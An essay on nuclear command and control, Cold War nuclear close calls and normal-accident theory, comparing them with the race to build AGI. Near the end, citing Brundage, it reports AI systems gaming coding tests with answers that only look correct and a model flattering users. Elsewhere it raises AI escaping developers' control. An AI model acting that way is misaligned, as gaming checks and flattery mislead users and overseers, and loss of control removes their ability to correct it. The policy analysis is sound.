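# The nuclear comparison in the race to artificial general intelligence: accidents, command and control, and the case for restraint

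## Nuclear command and control, and the AI competition it is compared with

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, send orders and prevent unauthorised use. The United States and the Soviet Union built the largest such systems during the Cold War. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but there have been false alarms and weapons accidents. Many people now look to that record for guidance on the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they draw opposite conclusions from it. AGI means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

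The nuclear comparison spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts that leading AI scientists signed a letter that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk, and that the UN Secretary-General proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Most public evidence about nuclear command concerns the United States. Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research organisation that publishes declassified records.

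### From warning to launch

An American response to a missile attack would begin with sensors. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars at sites from Alaska to Greenland then follow the missile (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Different military services added them over decades, each for its own purpose, and nobody designed them as a whole.

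*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, describes how staff turn raw sensor data into a judgement before it goes to the president. They collect reports of missile, air and space events, combine them with intelligence, and hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the warning is valid. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, then assesses how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The process uses two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, because a fault in one is unlikely to produce the same false reading in the other.

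If the assessment points to an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders, who explain the options. However, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that in exercises and real missile alerts over the preceding decade, key advisers often did not receive notice in time, and sometimes only the president and the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, were on the line. The president alone decides, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a satchel of prepared war plans.

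Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, also gives timings for the steps that follow. The president authenticates the order by reading a code from a card, the "biscuit", which takes a few seconds. The Pentagon's war room then needs a couple of minutes to format and transmit a message shorter than a tweet. The message specifies the war plan and start time, and includes a code to unlock the weapons and a second code that crews compare with one in their safe. Crews take a match as proof that the president gave the order, although it shows only that the message came from a command post holding the codes. Crews of the land-based Minuteman missiles can finish their checklist in little more than a minute, so as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the order. Submarines would need about 15 minutes. Strategic Command could try to cancel the order, but Blair thinks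 the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

Incoming missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive from Russian territory and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that detection, assessment and transmission would use enough of that time to leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. Blair estimates six minutes or less in some situations, after a briefing that may last 30 seconds. Both figures assume that the president wants to fire before the attack lands. The president could also wait, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea may survive an attack.

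### The always/never dilemma

Officially, an American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the 2020 handbook. Scholars call it a dilemma because the two demands conflict. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, observe that many measures that made the weapons more reliably available also made accidental or unauthorised use harder to prevent, and that many safeguards against such use made the weapons less reliably available.

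Alert forces serve the "always" half. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower approved a system in 1958 that let national authorities send nuclear-armed bombers into the air on warning, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them at their bases. Commanders can call back bombers after launch, but not missiles. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads stood on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American. China still stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, which serves the "never" half.

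Delegating launch authority guards against a different danger, that an enemy might kill the president or cut the lines of communication. Instructions that followed a presidential authorisation of May 1957 allowed American forces to use nuclear weapons when there was no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held launch authority of some kind between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. An officer who must be able to act when every link to Washington is broken needs everything required to issue a valid order, and could therefore also issue an unauthorised order that looks genuine to everyone further down the chain. Arceneaux adds that delegating early in a crisis endangers stability between the two sides. Blair dates the rollback of American delegation to the end of the Cold War, while Feaver and Geers cite reports of a plan to revoke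 at least some of the authority in 1976 and say that nobody outside government knows whether any of it survives.

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed, so that the missiles are not destroyed in their silos. American officials disagreed about it from the start, and the National Security Archive has published much of the argument. A government study written around 1960 doubted that anyone should launch missiles that could not be recalled based on a warning system alone. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, reportedly told a general that the United States would never do it while the two of them held office. Harold Brown argued in its favor in 1970, saying that a Soviet planner who expected the silos to be empty would see little point in attacking them. As defense secretary under President Carter,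 Brown supported adding a version of the option to the war plan. William Odom, a White House aide, objected in 1979 that the sensors were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". The option remained, and a directive from President Reagan said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but would leave Moscow uncertain. President Putin's remarks in 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar posture.

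Separate safeguards serve the "never" half. Crews of land-based missiles and submarines cannot launch without a code from outside. The two-person rule requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must understand the task and be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised action by the other. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that designers applied the same idea to the Titan II missile, placing its two launch switches too far apart for one person to turn both keys. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised people, such as a thief or a rogue officer without the code, from arming a nuclear weapon.

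Other parts guard against accidents. Inside a modern American warhead, a barrier shields the firing circuit from stray electricity. A switch in the barrier, called the "stronglink", lets power through only when it receives a complex pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to reproduce. Next to it is a "weaklink", a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, which fails early in a fire or crash, before the stronglink can give way. The design standard in the Department of Defense handbook allows a chance of premature nuclear detonation of at most one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million for each credible accident. The weaklink makes the weapon safer, but it also adds a part whose failure disables the weapon. According to the handbook, designers trade safety features against performance, and some warheads lack some of these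 features.

The standards and locks stop a weapon from going off by accident and a person from using it without authority, but they give no protection when a president, misled by a false warning, issues a valid order. The only safeguards against that error are the quality of the sensors, the judgement of the people who read them, and the time available to decide, which launch on warning cuts short.

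### Deterrence and the security dilemma

Deterrence theory helps explain why states accept such risks. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can attack without being destroyed in return, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. President Kennedy confronted this condition when he was briefed on a study of what would follow a US first strike. The study estimated that the Soviet response would kill or injure 30 million Americans, and Kennedy concluded that striking first was "not possible for us", according to the National Security Archive.

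Mutual assured destruction is stable only while each side trusts its own ability to retaliate. The security dilemma can weaken that trust, because steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe and lead them to respond. American planners wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missile bases and command centres within minutes of a warning. Soviet leaders could not easily tell that ability apart from preparation for a first strike, which gave them a reason to launch their own missiles sooner. Blair has argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning once the country's warning systems improved. Both governments ended up with less time to find out whether an alarm was real, even if neither wanted war.

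### The competition to build AGI

The leading AI builders are companies. The strongest publicly available models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. Meta competes with them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot follow some months behind. Writers on AI policy call such organisations frontier developers, a term that would also cover a state project building comparable models. Several of these developers aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who invoke nuclear weapons worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and can no longer be corrected or stopped. This resembles a failure of the "never" half of the nuclear rule, except that the AI systems would be acting on their own, which a warhead in storage does not do.

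Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) observed that by September 2025 companies were rapidly building AI agents into commercial systems. These programs can take the initiative and act across networks without direct human intervention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies, several of which discuss the years from 1938 to 1945, when physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory but nobody had yet tested one. Hatz sees an implicit parallel to the present, in which researchers expect more powerful systems soon, possibly including AGI or superintelligence.

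### Two claims inside one comparison

Shanahan's article is about whether states should put AI inside nuclear command systems. That is a different question from whether the race to build AGI resembles the nuclear arms race. People who say the races are alike are usually making two claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

One claim is that competition makes accidents more likely. In the nuclear case, fear of a surprise attack led states to put weapons on alert, give more people authority over them and shorten the time for decisions. The AI version of the claim is that developers who fear coming second train and release systems before they understand them. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with the economics of patent races. In the model, competition is especially dangerous when rivals are closely matched, and spending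 on safety can even raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and evidence from real companies is needed to show whether they behave this way.

The other claim is that rivals can still agree to limits. Washington and Moscow signed treaties on the number and type of their missiles while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. Klyman and Piliero add that the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union, reasoning that each side gains when the other's weapons are secure against misuse. But New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A study by Ding, which Hatz also reviews, found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies required close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each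 side risked exposing sensitive information about its own weapons.

A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone may accept that racing causes accidents and still think that no government could check whether a rival was keeping an agreement on AI. In that case, the nuclear record gives reason to fear accidents in an AI race but doesn't show how to prevent them.

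## Nuclear false alarms and weapons accidents, 1961 to 1995

The nuclear half of the comparison rests mainly on eight incidents between 1961 and 1995. Each was a close call, in which some of the barriers against a nuclear catastrophe failed but no catastrophe happened. In two, a bomber crash and a missile explosion, a damaged warhead might have detonated. In four, warning systems falsely reported an attack. In the other two, Soviet officers saw real American or NATO activity and took it, or may have taken it, for the start of a war. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House report, uses the phrase "near nuclear use" for such incidents, though historians disagree about how near several of them came.

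American officials investigated the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 at length, and many of their papers are now public. But accounts of the Soviet and Russian incidents rely far more on participants' memories years later.

### Damaged weapons: Goldsboro and Damascus

Early American bombs were fairly easy to keep safe because crews stored the nuclear core apart from the explosives. In the late 1950s the United States began to deploy weapons with the core sealed inside, which bombers could carry ready for use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the risk of an accidental detonation as a "negligible factor" because four separate control mechanisms had to operate first. In August 1958 an officer told President Eisenhower that with proper controls the probability "approaches zero". Both assurances appear in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014),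 a collection of declassified records.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two multi-megaton hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. During the breakup, cords pulled out the pins that kept the bombs' arming systems switched off, much as the crew would have done in wartime, and the arming sequence began in both weapons. The bomb that came closer to detonating landed almost intact, and a switch still set to "safe" prevented it from detonating. Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, later wrote that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

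The other bomb fell without its parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery it needed to detonate. The impact turned its safety switch to "armed" but also wrecked the switch's contacts. This showed that the switch was weak protection in a crash, even though the same kind had just kept the first bomb from detonating. Once the aircraft broke up, nobody could intervene, and the outcome depended entirely on the bombs' hardware.

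Sandia's engineers urged the Air Force to speed up a modification, already under way, that removed the cords. The Air Force kept flying nuclear-armed bombers around the clock for another seven years, and stopped only after a B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968. A safety review then limited the yearly risk of an accidental detonation to one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. Sandia also developed the stronglink and weaklink in this period. Older weapons lacked them, and in the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate how unsafe some of these weapons would be in a fire or crash. They listed four that needed urgent attention. According to the National Security Archive, the Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the four weapons remained a concern.

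One of the four was the B53 bomb, and the Titan II missile carried a version of it as its warhead. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) centres on an accident with one of these missiles near Damascus, Arkansas. On the evening of 18 September 1980 a maintenance worker dropped a heavy wrench socket down the silo. It fell about 80 feet, bounced and tore a hole in the missile's fuel tank. Fuel vapour filled the silo and the launch crew evacuated. Officers argued for hours over what to do, then sent two airmen back in. About eight and a half hours after the socket fell, the missile exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and throwing the warhead out of the silo.

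By then every barrier around the missile had failed, because the crew could not stop the leak or clear the vapour. The warhead's safety devices worked, and it neither detonated nor leaked radioactive material. The Air Force retired its last Titan II in 1987. Goldsboro and Damascus are the best-known cases of this kind, but in a chapter on assessing nuclear risk through case studies, Bennett counts thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

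### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning sensors picked up suspicious signals every day, and officers were used to sorting them. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate inquiry, counted 3,703 routine conferences among command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held another 147 over signals that might have meant a threat to North America. They escalated only four times to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders and starts preparations to protect the forces. They had never called the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

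Two of these four alarms came from real objects in the sky, and the other two came from inside NORAD's computers. On 3 October 1979 a coastal radar mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a missile from a submarine. William Odom, the White House aide who had opposed launch on warning, took the call at four in the morning. He told his superior that the alarm had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 one of four missiles on a Soviet training launch briefly seemed to be heading for the United States.

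On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine missiles. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation crossed into the live warning display. In a letter that the National Security Archive has published, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Many later accounts still repeat newspaper reports that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake.

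The direct lines from the sensors to other command posts still worked. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that the satellites and radars were operating normally and had detected nothing. They judged the warning false in under six minutes, as Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but Carter was not on board.

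Accounts conflict over how far the alert spread. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was closer to the records, but his memo also suggests points for officials to stress to Congress and the press, so he had reasons to play the incident down. Accounts also conflict over the date of a series of phone calls. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounts in a memoir that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launch. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball dates them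 to June 1980.

NORAD afterwards banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning all concerned, and it built a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, found an earlier false alarm involving test data for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They told NORAD that a missile was about to hit Florida.

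The alarms of June 1980 came from a message that NORAD sent constantly to the other command posts to show that the communication lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. On 28 May, two command posts saw thousands of missiles on their displays. The image vanished within seconds and the officers took no action.

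At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed a launch of land-based missiles, and later a screen at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and the displays at each command post showed a different attack.

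Even so, the alert lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everybody knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, this conference also triggered preparations for war, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to look for the fault. The false data reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

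NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data behind them. Its staff had been unable to see what they were sending to other command posts, so NORAD installed a screen that showed them. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Under new instructions, the officer would in most conditions first compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors.

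### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched Minuteman missiles (UPI, 2019), first one and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm. The software's checks also failed, since it rated the warning as highly reliable.

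Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was false. He could not have launched anything himself. In interviews years later, he said he had doubted the warning mainly because an American first strike would surely involve more than five missiles and because the satellite system was new and not fully trustworthy. Ground radars detected nothing, but they would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, so Petrov had to judge before any independent sensor could confirm or rule out an attack. American officers in 1979 and 1980 did not have to do this. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. Soviet engineers later added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, so most accounts rely on Petrov's memory.

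On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice never reached Russia's early-warning radar crews. The radar worked correctly, but to its operators the fast-climbing rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might have blinded the radars.

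The warning went up the chain of command, and President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", the Russian counterpart of the American nuclear football, was activated. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that this was its first use. The safeguard that worked was continued tracking, which showed operators within roughly ten minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. Officials then revised the procedures for passing on notices of such launches. The case counts as a false warning because Russian officers suspected an attack that did not exist, although their sensor data were accurate.

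### Misread intentions: B-59 and Able Archer

In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The American ships hunting them did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American forces dropped practice depth charges to signal the submarine B-59 to surface, and forced it up after its batteries ran down. The US Navy had issued a notice explaining these signals, but by most accounts it never reached the submarine crews. B-59's crew had endured extreme heat and repeated equipment failures, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

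What happened next is in dispute. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, gave the best-known account, in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In Orlov's version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the submarine was still underwater and wanted to use the nuclear torpedo. He then calmed down, consulted a political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

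According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. Aircraft were flying low over the submarine with searchlights and firing their guns nearby. Savitsky took this for an attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo to be made ready, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked his way down the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order to ready the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

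Arkhipov gave a public talk about the incident in 1997, which the National Security Archive has translated. He described the searchlights and gunfire, and said that a captain might have dived on instinct and then believed that war had begun. He said it became clear within a couple of minutes that the aircraft were firing past the submarine. He left out his own part and mentioned the nuclear torpedo only when quoting a newspaper headline. Arkhipov was the only living eyewitness to the scene on the tower when he spoke, but he was angry with the journalist who had revealed the story, so his omissions do little to settle what Savitsky ordered.

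Peace News compares the accounts of three officers on board and finds that in all of them Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was under water, then changed his mind. The sources also disagree about who could have authorised a launch. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, write that the submarines could launch without permission from central command. According to Peace News, Savitsky still needed the consent of two other senior officers on board. In either case, Moscow had no means of physically blocking a launch, and the decision lay with exhausted men who had no reliable news of whether a war had started.

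No corrective action followed this incident because the submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted for Moscow that December. The story stayed secret for more than thirty years. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was a response to the crisis as a whole.

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for moving from conventional to nuclear war. The 1983 exercise, held from 2 to 11 November, looked more realistic than earlier ones. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and messages that moved forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. Soviet intelligence had been watching for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, under Operation RYaN.

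On the evening of 2 November the Soviet air force put its fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany on heightened alert. It ordered one squadron in each regiment to load weapons and be ready to take off within 30 minutes. An American intelligence report issued a month later described an alert in another Soviet air army that included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Western intelligence failed as a safeguard because analysts took about a week to notice that Soviet air units had stopped routine flying.

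General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, did see the report about East Germany on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise the alert level of the real forces. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because the evidence did not justify a higher alert level. In a 1989 memo, which the National Security Archive has published, Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned later. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the episode in 1990 called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

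The exercise ended on schedule and the alert passed. Perroots then arranged for the most secret intelligence to reach the centre that tracked Soviet forces for NATO, and proposed moving the exercise away from a Soviet holiday in early November, when a halt in flying was hard to interpret. It remains unclear whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that they did not. In 1990 the advisory board, which had access to evidence those analysts had lacked, concluded that the Soviets "were genuinely worried". State Department historians who printed the Perroots memo in 2021 thought the available evidence was inconclusive. The Washington Post revealed in 2025 that the department had since deleted those pages from its official history. The National Security Archive has republished them.

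### Common features

None of the incidents began with an attempt to start a war, and several began with routine work: a maintenance job, a computer test, a check on communication lines, a yearly exercise and a scientific launch. The equipment and procedures that made this work dangerous often existed to keep forces ready. The bombs that fell near Goldsboro, North Carolina, were in the air because the Air Force wanted armed bombers flying at all times. Bomber crews started their engines in June 1980 because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape an attack.

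Different kinds of incident were stopped in different ways. Switches and other hardware prevented a detonation at Goldsboro and Damascus, where people could do little. In the NORAD alarms, officers could compare a false display with sensors that worked. Petrov and Perroots had to decide on incomplete information, as did the officers of B-59, who had no clear instructions for their situation.

Repairs usually fixed only the fault that had caused a particular false alarm. The separate test site could keep simulated attacks out of the live system, but it could not stop a failing chip in the communications equipment from causing a false alert. Brown warned Carter in 1980 that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another one, but he trusted the people who read the data. Sagan thought the false alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system.

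Secrecy also meant that outsiders, and sometimes the governments themselves, learned about these events late. The false readings of 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012, and the advisory board's report on Able Archer only in 2015. Other incidents may still be classified, especially in Russia, and crews may never have reported others.

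## The view that the close calls argue for restraint in AI

People who draw a case for restraint from the nuclear record argue that complex systems with little slack fail in ways nobody foresees, and that competition adds to the danger by shortening the time for decisions and rewarding people who cut corners. In their view, the Cold War ended without a nuclear catastrophe partly through luck. They point out that AI developers also compete and also build systems they do not fully understand. They conclude that developers should slow down together, because one that slows down alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful.

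### Normal accidents

The claim about complex systems comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A small fault there grew into a crisis because the operators misunderstood what the reactor was doing. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion that "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

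In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow traced such events to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly grasp. Tight coupling means steps follow each other fast and in a fixed order, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. Perrow expected a system with both properties to have an accident sooner or later, and he called this a normal accident. He counted nuclear weapons and military early warning among these systems.

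Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding a backup. Perrow thought this often made matters worse, because each backup is one more part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

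Researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) drew on fieldwork in air traffic control, on US Navy aircraft carriers and at a Californian power company. All three had far fewer failures than organisation theory had led the researchers to expect. Supporters of high-reliability theory, which grew out of this work, believe that an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, it has backups for critical functions, it trains its members in a strong safety culture, and it learns from its mistakes.

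### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of the American nuclear arsenal. He considered it a hard case for a pessimist, because the United States had a professional military under firm civilian control. He summarises the results in his half of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with Kenneth Waltz, who argued that states with nuclear weapons have every incentive to look after them.

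One of Sagan's cases shows how a backup can create a new danger. American radars at Thule in Greenland watched for Soviet missiles. If the link to Thule went dead, commanders could not tell whether the line had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed the base. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs circling overhead to report what had happened. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters imagined that the bomber might crash and set off one of its own weapons, which would have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack. A B-52 crashed near the base in 1968, without a nuclear detonation. Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

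Discipline also failed in places. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without outside authority. During the later investigation, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher commanders. At Vandenberg, a test base in California, Strategic Air Command put warheads on nine missiles. It then fired a tenth over the Pacific because the test was already scheduled, without anyone having considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch.

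Sagan argues that organisations learn so little from close calls mostly because of blame. Senior people would rather find fault with an operator than with a procedure they approved, and firing the operator is usually easier than changing the procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents. A strong shared culture can make the problem worse if members care more about the organisation's reputation than about its critics' arguments. The military changed no relevant procedures after the incidents in Montana and California, or after NORAD's test-tape alarm of the same month, and test data caused another false alarm in 1979.

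*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) finds weaknesses in Perrow's theory. Nobody has accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon, yet refineries and mines, which Perrow rated as less prone to accidents, have had many. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and her co-authors think risk depends on the design of the particular system, not on the industry. They also point out that a reader can take Sagan's cases as proof of luck or of robust defences.

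Good design helped at NORAD, where working sensors showed that the alarms were false, but luck played a part at Goldsboro and in General Perroots's decision during Able Archer. At the end of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan wrote that the military "performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected". The argument for restraint depends only on the claim that some of these incidents ended safely for reasons nobody had planned, not on an estimate of the probability of war.

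### Whether AI development is similar

AI fits Perrow's idea of complexity well. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes that developers train their models on more data than people can review and that researchers struggle to understand what happens inside them. He adds that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Some systems, for example, have learned to produce answers to coding problems that look right to a person but don't solve them.

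Perrow's theory applies less directly to AI development, which is less tightly coupled than nuclear command and control. Nobody can lengthen a missile's flight time, but a company can delay a model's release by a month. Most of the hurry in AI development comes from rivals, who could agree to slow down. The coupling would tighten if automated systems began reacting to one another. Brundage warns of a "flash war" in which military AI systems on both sides escalate before people understand what is going on, by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

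Brundage also presents evidence that companies already cut corners. As of September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Testing periods may have shrunk partly because companies had become better at testing, but Brundage argues that they would then have fixed more of the known or easily discoverable faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that it cheated on coding problems.

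None of this proves that competition caused the faults. A company that reserves the right to relax its safeguards expects pressure but has not necessarily given in to it, and new technology has faults even when its developers are not rushed. The evidence on security is harder to dismiss. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, judged that the companies were years from being able to stop a capable state from stealing their models. The companies continued their work even though they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

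Brundage thinks the Cold War rivals had the advantage of time, which AI developers lack. Mutual assured destruction took a long time to become a settled idea, and the two governments invested heavily in diplomacy and contacts between their militaries. In AI, a company's competitive position can change within weeks.

### Three risks of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the argument to governments. They identify three dangers for the United States if it races China to superintelligence. It could be overtaken or provoke a war, which are familiar dangers from earlier arms races, and it could lose control of the AI, which is a new one.

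At most one side can win a race, and it might not be the side that started it. A race could also lead to war because neither government could be sure where it stood. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't count AI capability, and tests of it are imprecise. Two governments could each believe that they were ahead, or each fear that the other was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. States that feared a shift in power have sometimes attacked first. There are reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and on this view a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

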